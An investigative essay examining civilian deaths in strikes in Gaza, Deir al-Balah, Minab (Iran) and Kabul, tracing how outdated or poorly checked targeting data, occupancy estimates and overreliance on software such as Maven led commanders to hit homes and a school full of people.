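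The exact time of the strike is uncertain. National Herald's *No contact with Gaza strip since Nov 16, says UN update* cites an OCHA bulletin that dates the loss of contact from 4 p.m. on 16 November, which would put the strike that evening or night, but Al Arabiya says it came at dawn. If it came at dawn on the 16th, the network was still working and a trace could have found some of the family. At either time, the formula would have given far too low a number, even with every tower in Gaza working.

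Fresh observation of the house would have had a better chance of revealing the people inside. Most of the family were under concrete, out of a drone's sight, so a few minutes of video might have shown nobody. But 52 people sheltering in a house have to fetch water and food, and over a day or two a drone crew would probably have noticed much more coming and going than four residents would produce. The army could also have waited longer to strike a tunnel than a man who might leave, unless fighters were about to use the tunnel. The army has not said whether anyone watched the house.

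### Warnings from inside and outside

From November 2023, senior officers in the US Joint Special Operations Command, who had access to the estimates, repeatedly told their Israeli counterparts that the model's assessments were catastrophically imprecise. Kingsley attributes this to two senior US military officials familiar with the conversations. The command runs the American military's most secretive raids and strikes, and its officers have long experience of strikes on individuals, so their criticism is unlikely to come from ignorance of how such strikes work.

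Israeli Air Force analysts spent November and December asking for more drone surveillance because they wanted to see the particular building, which the formula could not show them. The air force was also supposed to recheck estimates of civilian presence, but did not always do so. Kingsley doesn't specify what a recheck involved, which matters as much as how often it happened. An officer who only reran the formula with the latest phone count would learn whether more people had left the neighbourhood, but he would still be relying on the same assumptions about the house. A second estimate of four for the Malaka house might have made him more confident even though it was no more accurate than the first.

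The army could have tested the model by comparing its estimates for a sample of struck houses with the number of people found to have been there. It had checked Lavender in a similar way, by reviewing several hundred names by hand. But 11 officers involved in choosing targets told Kingsley that even when the military reviewed a strike, it rarely tried to count the civilians killed, which made it almost impossible to assess the model's accuracy.

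RUSI's commentary is more favourable to the estimates than most critics are, and finds no reason to doubt their accuracy given how sophisticated Israeli intelligence is. That inference seems weak, because the formula used little of that intelligence. It multiplied an old residents' list by a neighbourhood average. The commentary also finds no sign that the military was trying to learn from its strikes, although reports from journalists and the health ministry would have made many deaths fairly easy to verify.

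### The case for the tools

In a New York Times report on the evacuation map, later quoted by +972 Magazine, Brigadier General Udi Ben Muha said that it was "not a 100 percent perfect system" but gave officers the information they needed to make a decision. The Israeli officials in Beersheba presented the system as proof that the army was taking precautions, and one said that the evacuation orders had saved lives. But data can be good enough for choosing which district to warn next, or which road to keep open, without being good enough for deciding whether a particular house is nearly empty. An officer choosing a district or road needs to know only roughly where several hundred thousand people are, and an error of a few thousand may not change the choice.

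The military didn't answer Kingsley's questions about the occupancy model. It said in general terms that its methods follow the law, and it told The Washington Post that its data-processing tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made a human-led process more accurate.

Fox News' *Israeli-deployed AI in Gaza likely helps IDF reduce civilian casualties, expert says* gives the argument in more detail, relying mainly on Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington policy group that favours close US–Israeli military ties. He argued that pattern-finding software helps analysts narrow down likely targets and make fewer mistakes, with a human analyst and then a military lawyer deciding on each one. He said better maps of the tunnels also let troops block them at junctions without bringing down the homes above. In 2021, an Israeli bomb aimed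 at a tunnel had caused a residential building to collapse, killing civilians. Misztal said the army became "much more capable of operating surgically" as it learned the terrain and got better at using drones and other surveillance.

Parts of this are plausible, and blocking a tunnel from the ground would have spared the Malaka family. But Misztal was mostly describing tools that find tunnels, weapons and militants. Those tools can locate a tunnel correctly even when a separate calculation badly undercounts the people above it.

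Fox News supports the argument with an Associated Press analysis of health ministry data, which found that the proportion of women and children among the dead had fallen sharply. This is evidence that the pattern of killing changed, but it doesn't establish that the tools caused the change. The proportion can fall because fewer women and children are dying or because more men are, such as in ground fighting. The army was also using its automated systems in October 2023, when Airwars documented 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people, almost five times as many as it had found in any comparable period anywhere.

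Over the same months, commanders also tightened the limits on civilian harm, and Israel's use of munitions fell from nearly 15,000 a month in October and November 2023 to fewer than 2,500 a month between February and May 2024. RUSI's commentary attributes the slower rate of civilian deaths mainly to international pressure. Deaths would be expected to fall for any of these reasons, even if the occupancy estimates had not improved.

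If better tools had made each strike safer, deaths per munition should have fallen. In roughly the first seven weeks, Israel fired nearly 30,000 munitions and about 15,000 Palestinians died, or about one for every two munitions. By early September 2024, the ministry's total had passed 40,000, so at least 25,000 more people had died. Israel fired fewer than 30,000 munitions in the first eight months of that later period and was using them far more slowly by the spring, so the ratio probably rose. These totals combine fighters and civilians and include an unknown number killed in ground combat, so they can't show that air strikes became deadlier, but they don't support the claim that each one became safer.

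## Deir al-Balah, November 2019: a building on a target list that was thought to be empty

Four years before the strikes based on phone locations, the Israeli military bombed two homes on the edge of Deir al-Balah, a town in central Gaza, expecting no civilians to be there. The bombs killed nine members of one family. No published account of the strike mentions a tracked phone or says that software proposed the site. The site was on a target list, and officers had approved it five months earlier.

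The strike came near the end of two days of fighting that began on 12 November 2019, when Israel killed Baha Abu al-Ata, a senior Islamic Jihad commander. The group fired about 450 rockets into Israel. Israel hit about 100 of the group's sites, according to Ahronheim's *Israeli military says strike on Deir el-Balah compound that killed eight civilians*.

### The two homes

The homes belonged to two brothers, Rasmi al-Sawarka, 45, who also used the surname Abu Malhous, and Mohammad al-Sawarka, 40. Human Rights Watch visited the site six days after the strike, interviewed ten people, and reported that 21 people had lived there. The families had two caravans with metal walls and roofs, a small concrete living space, and pergolas roofed with palm leaves and plastic. The homes stood among fields, 50 metres from the nearest other structure, a makeshift house. Rasmi drew a police salary from the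 Palestinian Authority without going to work, and Mohammad herded goats, his brother-in-law said in The New York Times' *In Strike That Killed 5 Children, Israel Said It Took Out Gaza* (2019).

Shortly after midnight on 14 November, Mohammad's 12-year-old daughter, Nour, was lying awake in a pergola beside her sleeping parents and siblings. She ran when the first bomb fell, and another landed where the family had been sleeping. The strike killed Rasmi, his wife Mariam, Mohammad's wife Yousra, and five boys aged 1 to 13. Mohammad died of his injuries about a week later, which is why early reports give eight deaths. Another woman and nine children were among the injured.

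Human Rights Watch says three bombs fell at about 12:15 a.m. Two Gaza rights groups, the Palestinian Center for Human Rights (2019) and Al Mezan (2019), recorded four missiles at about 12:25. The three large craters at the site support the lower count.

### The military's changing account

That morning Avichay Adraee, the military's Arabic-language spokesman, posted a photograph of a man he named as Rasmi Abu Malhous. He said the strike had targeted this man, the head of Islamic Jihad's rocket unit in central Gaza. Islamic Jihad replied that the man in the photograph was a different commander, from Rafah in the south, and was still alive. Rasgon (2019), in *IDF official admits post alleging strike targeted terrorist may be ‘imprecise’*, reports that the Israeli newspaper Haaretz traced the spokesman's information to a channel on the messaging app Telegram. Defence officials told Haaretz that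 military intelligence knew nothing of it. Adraee conceded on 17 November that his announcement "may not be precise".

The false identification can't explain the bombing. According to The Times of Israel's *IDF probing deaths of 8 family members in Gaza strike* (2019), which summarises the Haaretz report, the military had meant to destroy Islamic Jihad infrastructure, not to kill a commander. The attack would achieve that aim whether or not anyone was there, so its aim gave officers no reason to check for people. In the later strikes on suspects' homes, officers at least had to ask whether a particular man was in.

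On 15 November the military said it had expected no harm to civilians and was investigating, but it still described the site as Islamic Jihad infrastructure. In December it said its staff had wrongly classified the homes as a "military compound". Middle East Eye's *Israel says filing error to blame for strike that killed nine members* reports that the correct label would have been a civilian complex "with some military activity".

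Two months later, the military gave Trew (2020) a slightly different version, reported in *How Israel is ‘bombing Gaza blind’ with old intelligence*. It again said it had identified the target as an Islamic Jihad military compound, which Trew took as a retreat from the December admission. But in the same statement the military conceded that the compound had not been closed off or used only for military activity, so the two versions differ mainly in emphasis.

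### When anyone last examined the site

The military says that its Southern Command, which is responsible for Gaza, approved the target in June 2019 and that staff then vetted it several times, most recently a few days before the strike. By contrast, Haaretz first reported, according to The Times of Israel's summary, that the site had entered the "target bank" several months earlier, that nobody had updated the list in recent months, and that nobody had made an additional check that the building was empty. Levy (2019), in the Haaretz column *No one in Israel knew they were committing a massacre*, cites the same report as finding that nobody had re-examined the target for at least a year.

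"Several months" fits well with a first approval in June. A year is hard to reconcile with that date unless the officers who approved the site were relying on older information.

The military and Haaretz disagree about the last check, but the military could be right that someone reviewed the entry and Haaretz right that nobody checked for civilians. At the end of November a military spokesperson told Haaretz that professionals had "validated this incrimination again a few days before the attack". To incriminate a site, in this usage, is to establish that it is a military target. An analyst could do that by finding new signs of Islamic Jihad activity, without asking whether anyone lived there.

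In its published statements, the military doesn't describe any search for residents. Ahronheim reports that its investigators concentrated on actions "that could have brought forward information about civilian activity in the compound". They would have been unlikely to do so if someone had looked for civilians and had good reason to conclude that there were none. The military also doesn't say in these statements what the last reviewer consulted, which could have been anything from a new aerial image to the existing target file.

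### How an approval took the place of knowledge

Trew interviewed two members of the Israeli air force, whom she calls A and B. Neither had worked on this strike, but they described how a site becomes a target. A researcher needs two independent types of intelligence that point to the site. After senior officers approve it, a computer system flags the site if it is too close to a sensitive building such as a hospital or mosque, and lawyers advise on the expected civilian harm. The site then joins thousands of others in a target bank for the next round of fighting.

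If the al-Sawarka homes went through these steps, the label "military compound" could have led planners to rule out civilians at the start. People don't normally raise children in a closed military compound, so a planner who accepted the label would have had little reason to expect civilians there. The system for flagging sites such as hospitals would not have caught two caravans in a field. A said that lawyers asked the team whether it thought a strike was proportionate but did not examine how the team had reached its answer. If the team expected no civilian harm, almost any military value would have been enough for it to judge the strike proportionate.

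Several people could therefore have signed off on an estimate of zero without any of them checking it, and each signature would have made the next person more confident. A planner who opens an approved entry months later can reasonably assume that someone has already checked who is there, especially if the record shows repeated vetting.

The airmen said protocol was supposed to prevent this. Each target had a "use by" date, after which researchers had to find two new sources to keep it. A large Hamas base might go a year without a check, but less permanent structures, such as the al-Sawarkas' huts, had to be checked for civilians every few months. But A said there were too many targets for the number of researchers, and that some went unchecked for more than a year. Expired targets stayed in the bank, and the air force bombed them anyway. Researchers preferred to look for new targets, and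 their superiors rewarded them for it.

Both men also said there were too few drones to look at every site before a strike, because all of Israel's security services shared them. The air force watched moving targets, such as commanders, but usually not fixed ones. The November operation fits that pattern, at least for the commander. A military spokesman told The New York Times that Israel had followed Abu al-Ata for ten days and held off because he surrounded himself with civilians. No published account describes anyone watching the al-Sawarka homes.

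A shortage of drones is a reasonable explanation for not observing a target that appears in the middle of a battle, but a much weaker one when the target has been on a list for five months. Suppose the target bank held 5,000 fixed sites. Filming each for half an hour in daylight would take 2,500 hours, which two drones flying ten hours a day could complete in about four months. Analysts would need more time to study the video, and half an hour might miss a family that was out or indoors, but nobody would have to do the work during the fighting.

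The timing of a check matters less here than at a house where a suspect has just arrived, because the same families were there every day. The brothers' cousin, Hamdan Abu Malhous, told Trew that the children played outside from sunrise to sunset. Human Rights Watch argues that aerial surveillance, or asking people who knew the area, should have revealed the two families. That is convincing for a daytime check at any point in those five months, but less certain for a drone arriving at midnight, when most of the family were asleep and some were under metal roofs.

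### Wrong from the start, or out of date

Early coverage mostly described the intelligence as old. The Times of Israel's *Despite IDF admitting info false, its posts on strike that killed family* (2019), citing Haaretz, reports that the military had previously identified the home as a site controlled by Islamic Jihad but had not recently confirmed this. On that account, the target-list entry may once have been right, but it may also have been wrong already when Southern Command approved it in June.

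The evidence strongly suggests that the military was wrong from the start about whether civilians lived there. Relatives and neighbours estimate that the families arrived between at least ten and twenty years before the strike, and even the shortest estimate puts them on the site long before June 2019. Trew examined satellite images from 2008, 2014, 2016 and shortly before the attack, and the structures appear in all of them. The images can't show who was living there, but they fit what the neighbours said. The military also said that staff had put the homes in the wrong category, not that the site had changed since they classified it.

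It is harder to establish whether Islamic Jihad ever used the site. The military says there was military activity there before and during the fighting, but it has never said what kind. All seven adults Human Rights Watch asked knew of nothing that might have made the homes a target, and Trew saw nothing obviously military above ground in the images. If the group had used the site and then stopped, that part of the entry was out of date as well.

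Mohammad may have had some connection with Islamic Jihad, which said he worked for it in a civilian role, mediating disputes between families. One relative told Human Rights Watch that he was a member, while six other people said he belonged to no armed group. Neighbours told the Associated Press that Rasmi's brother was an Islamic Jihad commander who lived in the home but was away that night. If they meant Mohammad, they were wrong that he was away, since the strike fatally injured him. A civilian job with the group might explain why analysts linked his home to it, but the military has not said so.

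An outdated entry needs a different remedy from one that was wrong from the start. A "use by" date helps with outdated entries, such as the one that still listed a school in Minab, Iran, as a military site in February 2026. It helps much less with an entry that was never right, because a researcher who finds two new signs of military activity can renew it for another few months and still not know about the children. To correct the Deir al-Balah entry, someone had to ask who lived in the building.

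### The inquiry and the answers to it

In December, Aviv Kochavi, the chief of staff, accepted the findings of the military's inquiry into the whole operation and concluded that it had achieved its goals. On the al-Sawarka strike, the military said the review had produced recommendations to reduce the recurrence of "irregular events". It did not say what the recommendations were or whether it had held anyone accountable. The National's *Israeli army admits error over deadly Gaza attack* reports that the army promised to learn from its "mistakes" and blamed Islamic Jihad for placing military assets among civilians.

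The families lived at the site, and their homes would have been occupied even if it had been fenced. The inquiry's main explanation was that the site "was not a closed compound" and that civilians were in fact present, which makes the deaths sound like the result of people wandering into a military area.

Rasmi's relatives rejected the findings. iNFOnews' *Israeli army*, an Associated Press report, quotes Mohammed Abu Malhous, a 19-year-old who lost his parents and three siblings, calling the investigators liars and asking why nobody would be punished. He said the house was well known in the area. Another relative, Hamdan al-Sawarka, said the family hoped to sue the army in Israeli courts, and urged the Palestinian Authority to take the case to the International Criminal Court.

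In February 2020, Human Rights Watch concluded that the strike had apparently violated the laws of war because the military had failed to assess the target carefully or take all feasible precautions. The army told Trew that the group's report was "factually unfounded, deficient and biased". Proof of some military activity at the site would not fully rebut the group's conclusion, since an attacker must still try to spare the civilians in a home that fighters also use.

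Yael Stein of the Israeli rights group B'Tselem told Trew that the military never examines policy when it investigates itself. Yehuda Shaul, who founded Breaking the Silence, a group of Israeli veterans, said that the military checks whether the rules were broken, when the rules are the problem. In his view, most of the civilians killed in Gaza had died "according to protocol".

Whether that applies here depends on which account of the last check is right. If nobody had updated the entry since June, as Haaretz reported, staff had probably broken the rule the airmen described, and better discipline might have saved the family. The military says staff vetted the site several times under the normal process. If so, the process let them keep approving two family homes as a target without finding out that 21 people lived there, and Shaul's criticism is the stronger one.

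## Minab, February 2026: a school still listed as a military site

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in the south of the country. A preliminary US military inquiry found that the United States was responsible. The building had once been part of the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and US intelligence still listed it as military. That entry seems to have been right until the building became a school, unlike the entry for the two homes in Deir al-Balah, which was probably wrong from the start.

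Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The prosecutor of Minab county gave a total of 156 in April: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician from the clinic next door and a six-month-old fetus. Of the dead students, 73 were boys, whose classrooms were on the ground floor, although most reports call the school a girls' school.

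Earlier totals were higher. *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, a March CNN report by Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, cited Iranian state media's count of 168 children and 14 teachers. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gave at least 175 deaths. The prosecutor described 168 as the previous figure for all the dead, so some reports may have mistaken a total for a count of children. His revision deserves some trust because he lowered a number that his government had reason to keep high, and Airwars found independent sources for 152 of his 156 names.

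### Ten years of images

Satellite images show how the site changed. CNN described several in a July report that Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarised. Others appear in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* and in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post about a Bloomberg investigation. Al Jazeera (2026) cited imagery from the morning of the strike.

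| Date of image | What is visible | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2013 | The school building and the base on the same grounds | Xinhua |
| 2016 | A fence between them, and a separate entrance for the school | Xinhua |
| 2017 | An outdoor play area | Newswav |
| 2018 | Brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Erfan |
| December 2025 | Many people playing in the yard | Xinhua |
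| 28 February 2026, 10:23 a.m. | The school, still intact | Al Jazeera |

The reported dates don't fit the simple explanation that someone relied on an old picture alone, though most accounts blame old intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old, but an image from 2019 would have shown the fence, the separate entrance and the playground. CNN's sources said the intelligence on the school was ten years old, which would date it to about when the fence went up.

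If the seven-year figure is right, the military had a picture of a school and still classified the building as part of a base. The most likely explanation is that someone classified it before the fence went up and later reviewers kept the label. A newer picture would have helped only if the person looking at it had asked what the building was.

### How the label reached a missile

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains a database of potential targets. Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received "target coding" from the agency that labeled the school as military, according to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran*. Central Command then used the outdated information to create the target coordinates, Cohen and colleagues reported. Both reports rely on unnamed people briefed on the preliminary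 findings.

The pattern of damage supports them. Newswav describes at least six precise strikes inside the naval compound and a seventh that appears to have hit the school directly. Amnesty International also concluded that the school itself was targeted, which makes a stray missile unlikely. Al Jazeera argued in early March that the strike was probably deliberate. Someone very likely aimed at the building, but the DIA's label is enough to explain why, and no published evidence indicates that the people who chose it knew it was a school.

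At least one US intelligence analyst had apparently noticed the change and flagged it in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to The Decoder's summary of a Los Angeles Times report. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the information never reached commanders. At least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and in 2020 the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

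Seven years before the strike, an analyst had looked at the building and apparently understood what it was, unlike in the Gaza failures, where nobody looked at the particular house. The military could have corrected the entry without a drone or a new image if it had had a way to get the analyst's observation into the target file, or had at least searched its other systems before using the file.

Staff also reviewed the building several times without updating the database. A letter to the Defense Secretary, published by Senator Kaine's office, complains that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target after the analyst raised concerns. The letter cites public reporting, so it doesn't independently confirm the story about the analyst. If the reporting is accurate, each review probably made the wrong entry look more reliable, as repeated vetting may have done at Deir al-Balah.

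US doctrine also includes an optional check called target vetting, in which staff examine whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it for strikes on the first day of a campaign. Central Command did review targets before the war, but it remains unclear whether anyone asked for vetting. If commanders skipped it, they need to make it compulsory, but if analysts vetted the school and passed it, compulsory vetting in the same form could pass another school.

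Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once led Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Counterterrorism units mostly hunted individuals and had to locate each one anew. A war against a state involves thousands of buildings, and someone has to keep the records on them current for years before anyone needs them.

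### The bypassed warnings

CNN's July report, citing three unnamed sources, said that both MIDB and MARS displayed warnings that the information on Iranian targets had to be updated before use. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes the warnings as part of the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. Senior commanders went ahead despite them. Cohen's follow-up article for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that two of the sources gave "expediency" as the reason.

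According to Xinhua's summary, Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly in the last stage before the war and for weeks afterwards. Analysts could not update everything, so they began with "high-tier" targets, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which can move and posed the most direct threat to US forces. Many "low-tier" entries, including the school's, were still out of date when the bombing began. One source said the military knew within days of the strike that old information was to blame.

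That was a sensible order for the checks, but it doesn't explain why commanders approved the entries that nobody had checked. Surprise is a good reason to hit a base early, before its crews and boats disperse. But buildings don't move, so commanders could have left the doubtful ones for later in the week.

Checking the targets would not have been an enormous job. Erfan reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If an analyst had spent half an hour checking each one against a recent image, the work would have taken about 500 hours, or one eight-hour day for about 63 people. A base with a dozen buildings would take longer, but analysts had already updated many of the high-tier entries, and the military had been planning for more than a day.

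No named official has confirmed that commanders bypassed the warnings. Xinhua, The New Arab and Common Dreams all carried the story, but they were repeating CNN, so they add no evidence. The claim is still plausible because it fits the volume of strikes and the separate reports of outdated entries. It remains unclear how specific the warnings were. If the same alert appeared on every Iranian target, a commander could learn from it that the whole list was old, but not that one building on it had a playground.

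### The missing staff

Bloomberg's investigation, as Erfan retells it, also points to staff cuts. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon cut about 90 percent of the staff who worked on reducing civilian harm, leaving fewer than 20 people. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but it attributes these findings to officials involved in the military's internal review.

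Central Command's spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied to TribLive that only one person was working on the mission, but he gave no other number. In the same article, a former Pentagon official said the military's no-strike lists, which record places it must not attack, such as schools and hospitals, were already known to be out of date when he worked there. He said the work of updating them stopped after the cuts.

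Wes Bryant was a senior adviser at the Pentagon's new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence until he lost the post in spring 2025. He told ProPublica he couldn't help thinking about what might have been different.

The cuts can't have caused the original mistake, because the entry was already wrong in 2019. It stayed wrong while the civilian-protection programme was growing. But someone compiling a no-strike list starts with schools, while a targeting analyst starts with a list of military sites, so the two could have caught different errors. Minab's school had its own website, so it was not hard to find. Reuters (2026) used archived copies of the website to establish that the school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard compound.

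### What a fresh look would have had to show

A re-check could have found that the building was a school, or that children were there that morning. Either finding should have stopped the strike, but the two require very different kinds of observation.

A satellite image from the previous month could have shown that the building was a school. Live video wasn't necessary, because the building's use had not changed for years. A football pitch alone is weak evidence, since military bases have them too, but a pitch together with playground markings, a separate gate and a wall between the building and the base is much harder to explain as anything but a school. The Asser Institute commentary *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* argues that more recent imagery would clearly have identified the school. That seems right, provided that someone had asked an analyst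 to identify the building without first telling them it was listed as military.

Finding the children would have depended much more on timing. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* estimates that 170 to 264 students were present. During lessons most of them would have been indoors, and a drone might have filmed an empty yard. But the school had just announced it was closing because the war had begun, and parents were on their way. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said she was standing in the yard with her preschoolers when the first missile hit the steps. In daylight, a crew watching at that moment would almost certainly have seen them.

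The time of the strike is in dispute. Local officials put it at about 10:45 a.m., Zakeri at around 11:16, and an Iranian newspaper at 11:20. The later times seem more likely. One mother said a teacher first rang her at 11, and The New York Times found that the first social media reports appeared shortly after 11:30. The officials may have given the time of the first explosions at the base. Many bereaved parents said they had half an hour or less between the first notice and the strike, so a drone that left at 10:30 might have recorded neither the preschoolers nor the parents at the gate.

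The weapon made a late check even harder. The missiles were Tomahawks, cruise missiles that ships or submarines fire from hundreds of kilometres away. At roughly 880 kilometres an hour, a Tomahawk takes about 40 minutes to cover 600 kilometres, and it has no crew who could see children at the target. Operators can redirect newer versions in flight, but they need someone watching the site to tell them that civilians are there.

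Planners who knew the building was a school could also have worked out that children were probably inside. The strike fell late on a Saturday morning, when a school would normally be full because the Iranian working week starts on Saturday. But planners could not have safely inferred from an absence of civilians that the building was military. If the school had sent everyone home two hours earlier, live video might have shown an empty yard, and a commander who still thought the building was military would have taken that as permission to destroy it.

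### The dispute over AI

Central Command ran the campaign with the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps staff choose targets and weapons. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that the command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets in Iran (Klare, 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The Decoder reports that Maven included Anthropic's language model Claude, and that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day.

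Those reports led many people to suspect that AI had picked the school. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. The officials who spoke to The New York Times in March also thought the strike was probably a human mistake of a kind common in wartime. The label seems to have come from a database that people maintained by hand, long before anyone connected a language model to Maven.

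Bloomberg's later account is compatible with this. Erfan reports that the investigators listed overreliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside old intelligence and the staff cuts, so his headline overstates their finding. Staff used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes, work that had once taken hours. Some people at Central Command expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, and it didn't. So AI may not have put the school on the list, but people may have checked the list less carefully because they believed a program was doing it for them.

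Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added functions to Maven to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and point out inconsistencies. The change suggests that the old version had no such check, in which case the staff who expected one were relying on a feature that didn't exist. It doesn't prove that the old version malfunctioned.

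This account is hard to reconcile with CNN's, because if the databases already displayed warnings about old Iranian entries, commanders did not need Maven to learn that the intelligence was out of date. The accounts could both be true if the warnings appeared in MIDB and MARS but not on the Maven screens that staff used, or if staff assumed that Maven had dealt with them. Nobody has published enough about the software to establish whether either happened. When reporters asked whether AI had a role in the strike, Hegseth's office referred them to Central Command, which declined to comment because of the investigation, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Amnesty International USA noted in June that Anthropic's chief executive had said he did not know whether or how the military had used the company's software to select targets in Iran.

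Better software would also have needed the right information. It could have caught the contradiction in seconds by comparing the DIA's entry with a current satellite image or the 2019 analyst's note, but if it had read only the official database, it would have found an entry that several reviewers had confirmed.

### An investigation that stayed unpublished

The military normally assesses a strike in three stages. Cohen's sources said that it completed the first two within a week, and that these indicated US responsibility. In the last stage, analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Nobody had ordered that review by early July. One source called this "damage control" and said that leaders feared a repeat of 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted President Trump's claim to have obliterated Iran's nuclear sites.

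A US official gave a different reason. The Pentagon had opened a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command, and the official said it was meant to replace the usual review because agencies involved in the strike should not judge it. That is a fair concern about the DIA, whose data seem to have been wrong, but it doesn't explain why Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned from interviews while it was still bombing Iran. Other buildings on the list may have had the same kind of faulty entry, and the people choosing targets needed to know that.

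The general submitted findings in April. On 19 May, Central Command's head said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Lawmakers demanded the findings again in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). The official who spoke to Cohen said the delay came from failures that went back years and involved several layers of mistakes. In September, officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months, and the Pentagon still had not released it.

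Outsiders can use images, videos and lists of names to confirm what the building was, that a precise weapon hit it and roughly how many people died. They cannot check the claims about the analyst's note, the bypassed warnings or what staff expected of Maven, because these all come from unnamed officials or from press accounts of unpublished findings. According to AP (2026), the United States had not formally accepted blame by early July, saying only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base.

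President Trump has gone further and questioned whether the missile was American. He first suggested that Iran was responsible. TIME (2026) reported that when journalists asked him in March about evidence of a Tomahawk, he said another country could have fired it. In July he told Fox News that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible", but he doubted that anyone could ever say what had happened. He also suggested, without offering evidence, that pictures of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

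The fragments are the weakest part of the case, because Iranian state media displayed them and TIME could not verify where they came from. The other evidence is much stronger. The New York Times verified a video of a Tomahawk hitting the base beside the school that day, the Pentagon published footage of its ships firing Tomahawks at Iran, and neither Iran nor Israel is known to have any. The U.S. military's early assessment also pointed to the United States. A Tomahawk flies to coordinates that its operators load, so the Pentagon should be able to tell from its records whether it aimed one at the school.

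## Kabul, August 2021: hours of live video that did not prevent ten civilian deaths

A live view of the target was not enough to protect civilians in Kabul on 29 August 2021. US forces followed a white Toyota with drones for eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile in the courtyard of its driver's home. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The military first said it had stopped an attack by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State, and took 19 days to admit its mistake.

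### A white Corolla

Three days before the strike, a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and at least 170 Afghans at Kabul's airport, where US troops were evacuating people. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said at a briefing on the strike that the military had received more than 60 reports about imminent threats in the 36 hours before it, and that some of them conflicted (U.S. Central Command, 2021). A white Toyota Corolla came up repeatedly, and the strongest lead was a house that ISIS-K planners were supposedly using.

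As many as six Reaper drones were watching the house when a white Corolla pulled up at 8:52 a.m. The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer at Nutrition and Education International, a California-based aid group, who had come to pick up his boss's laptop. Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand report in *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* that commanders did not know who he was when they began tracking him.

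The original intelligence may have been largely right. *Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) draws on 66 pages of military records that The New York Times obtained through a lawsuit. The records describe a rocket attack on the airport the day after the strike, launched from about 200 metres from the house. The newspaper's journalists identified the attackers' vehicle as a white Toyota.

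But Corollas are the most common cars in Afghanistan, as a former US official points out in Just Security's *Reexamining the Fundamentals of the Drone Program After the Kabul Strike*. If twenty innocent drivers stopped in that street in a morning and one in ten drove a white Corolla, two would match the description. The house was most likely the home of Ahmadi's boss, who denies any ties to Islamic State. According to a New York Times report carried by NZ Herald, analysts later considered whether the real safe house was a neighbouring one.

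### Eight hours of ordinary errands

The drones followed Ahmadi through a working day. Savage, Schmitt and colleagues (2022), in *Newly declassified video shows US killing of 10 civilians in drone strike*, describe how analysts misread much of it. Together with McKenzie's timeline and the records Khan obtained, their account gives this sequence:

| Time | What the drones recorded | What analysts concluded | What was happening |
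| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8:52 a.m. | Two men collect a bag from the house | The bag held explosives, since the airport bomber had used a black backpack | They were picking up a laptop |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Men load containers into the boot | The containers held explosives | Ahmadi was taking water home |
| Through the day | The car makes stops across the city, and men get in and out | The driver was taking an erratic route to avoid cameras | He was running errands and giving colleagues lifts |
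| 4:51 p.m. | A man shuts a gate behind the car | He was a plotter at a staging point | Ahmadi had come home |

Each scene was weak evidence, because an innocent driver could easily have produced it. Suppose drones would see people loading containers into nine out of ten bombers' cars and eight out of ten cars used for aid work. Seeing this should raise the odds that a car belongs to a bomber by only an eighth. But an analyst who already suspects a bomber may believe he has seen explosives going into the boot, which would be almost conclusive evidence. The records cite the "careful handling and size" of one package as grounds for thinking it was explosive, but people also take care with laptops and heavy containers of water.

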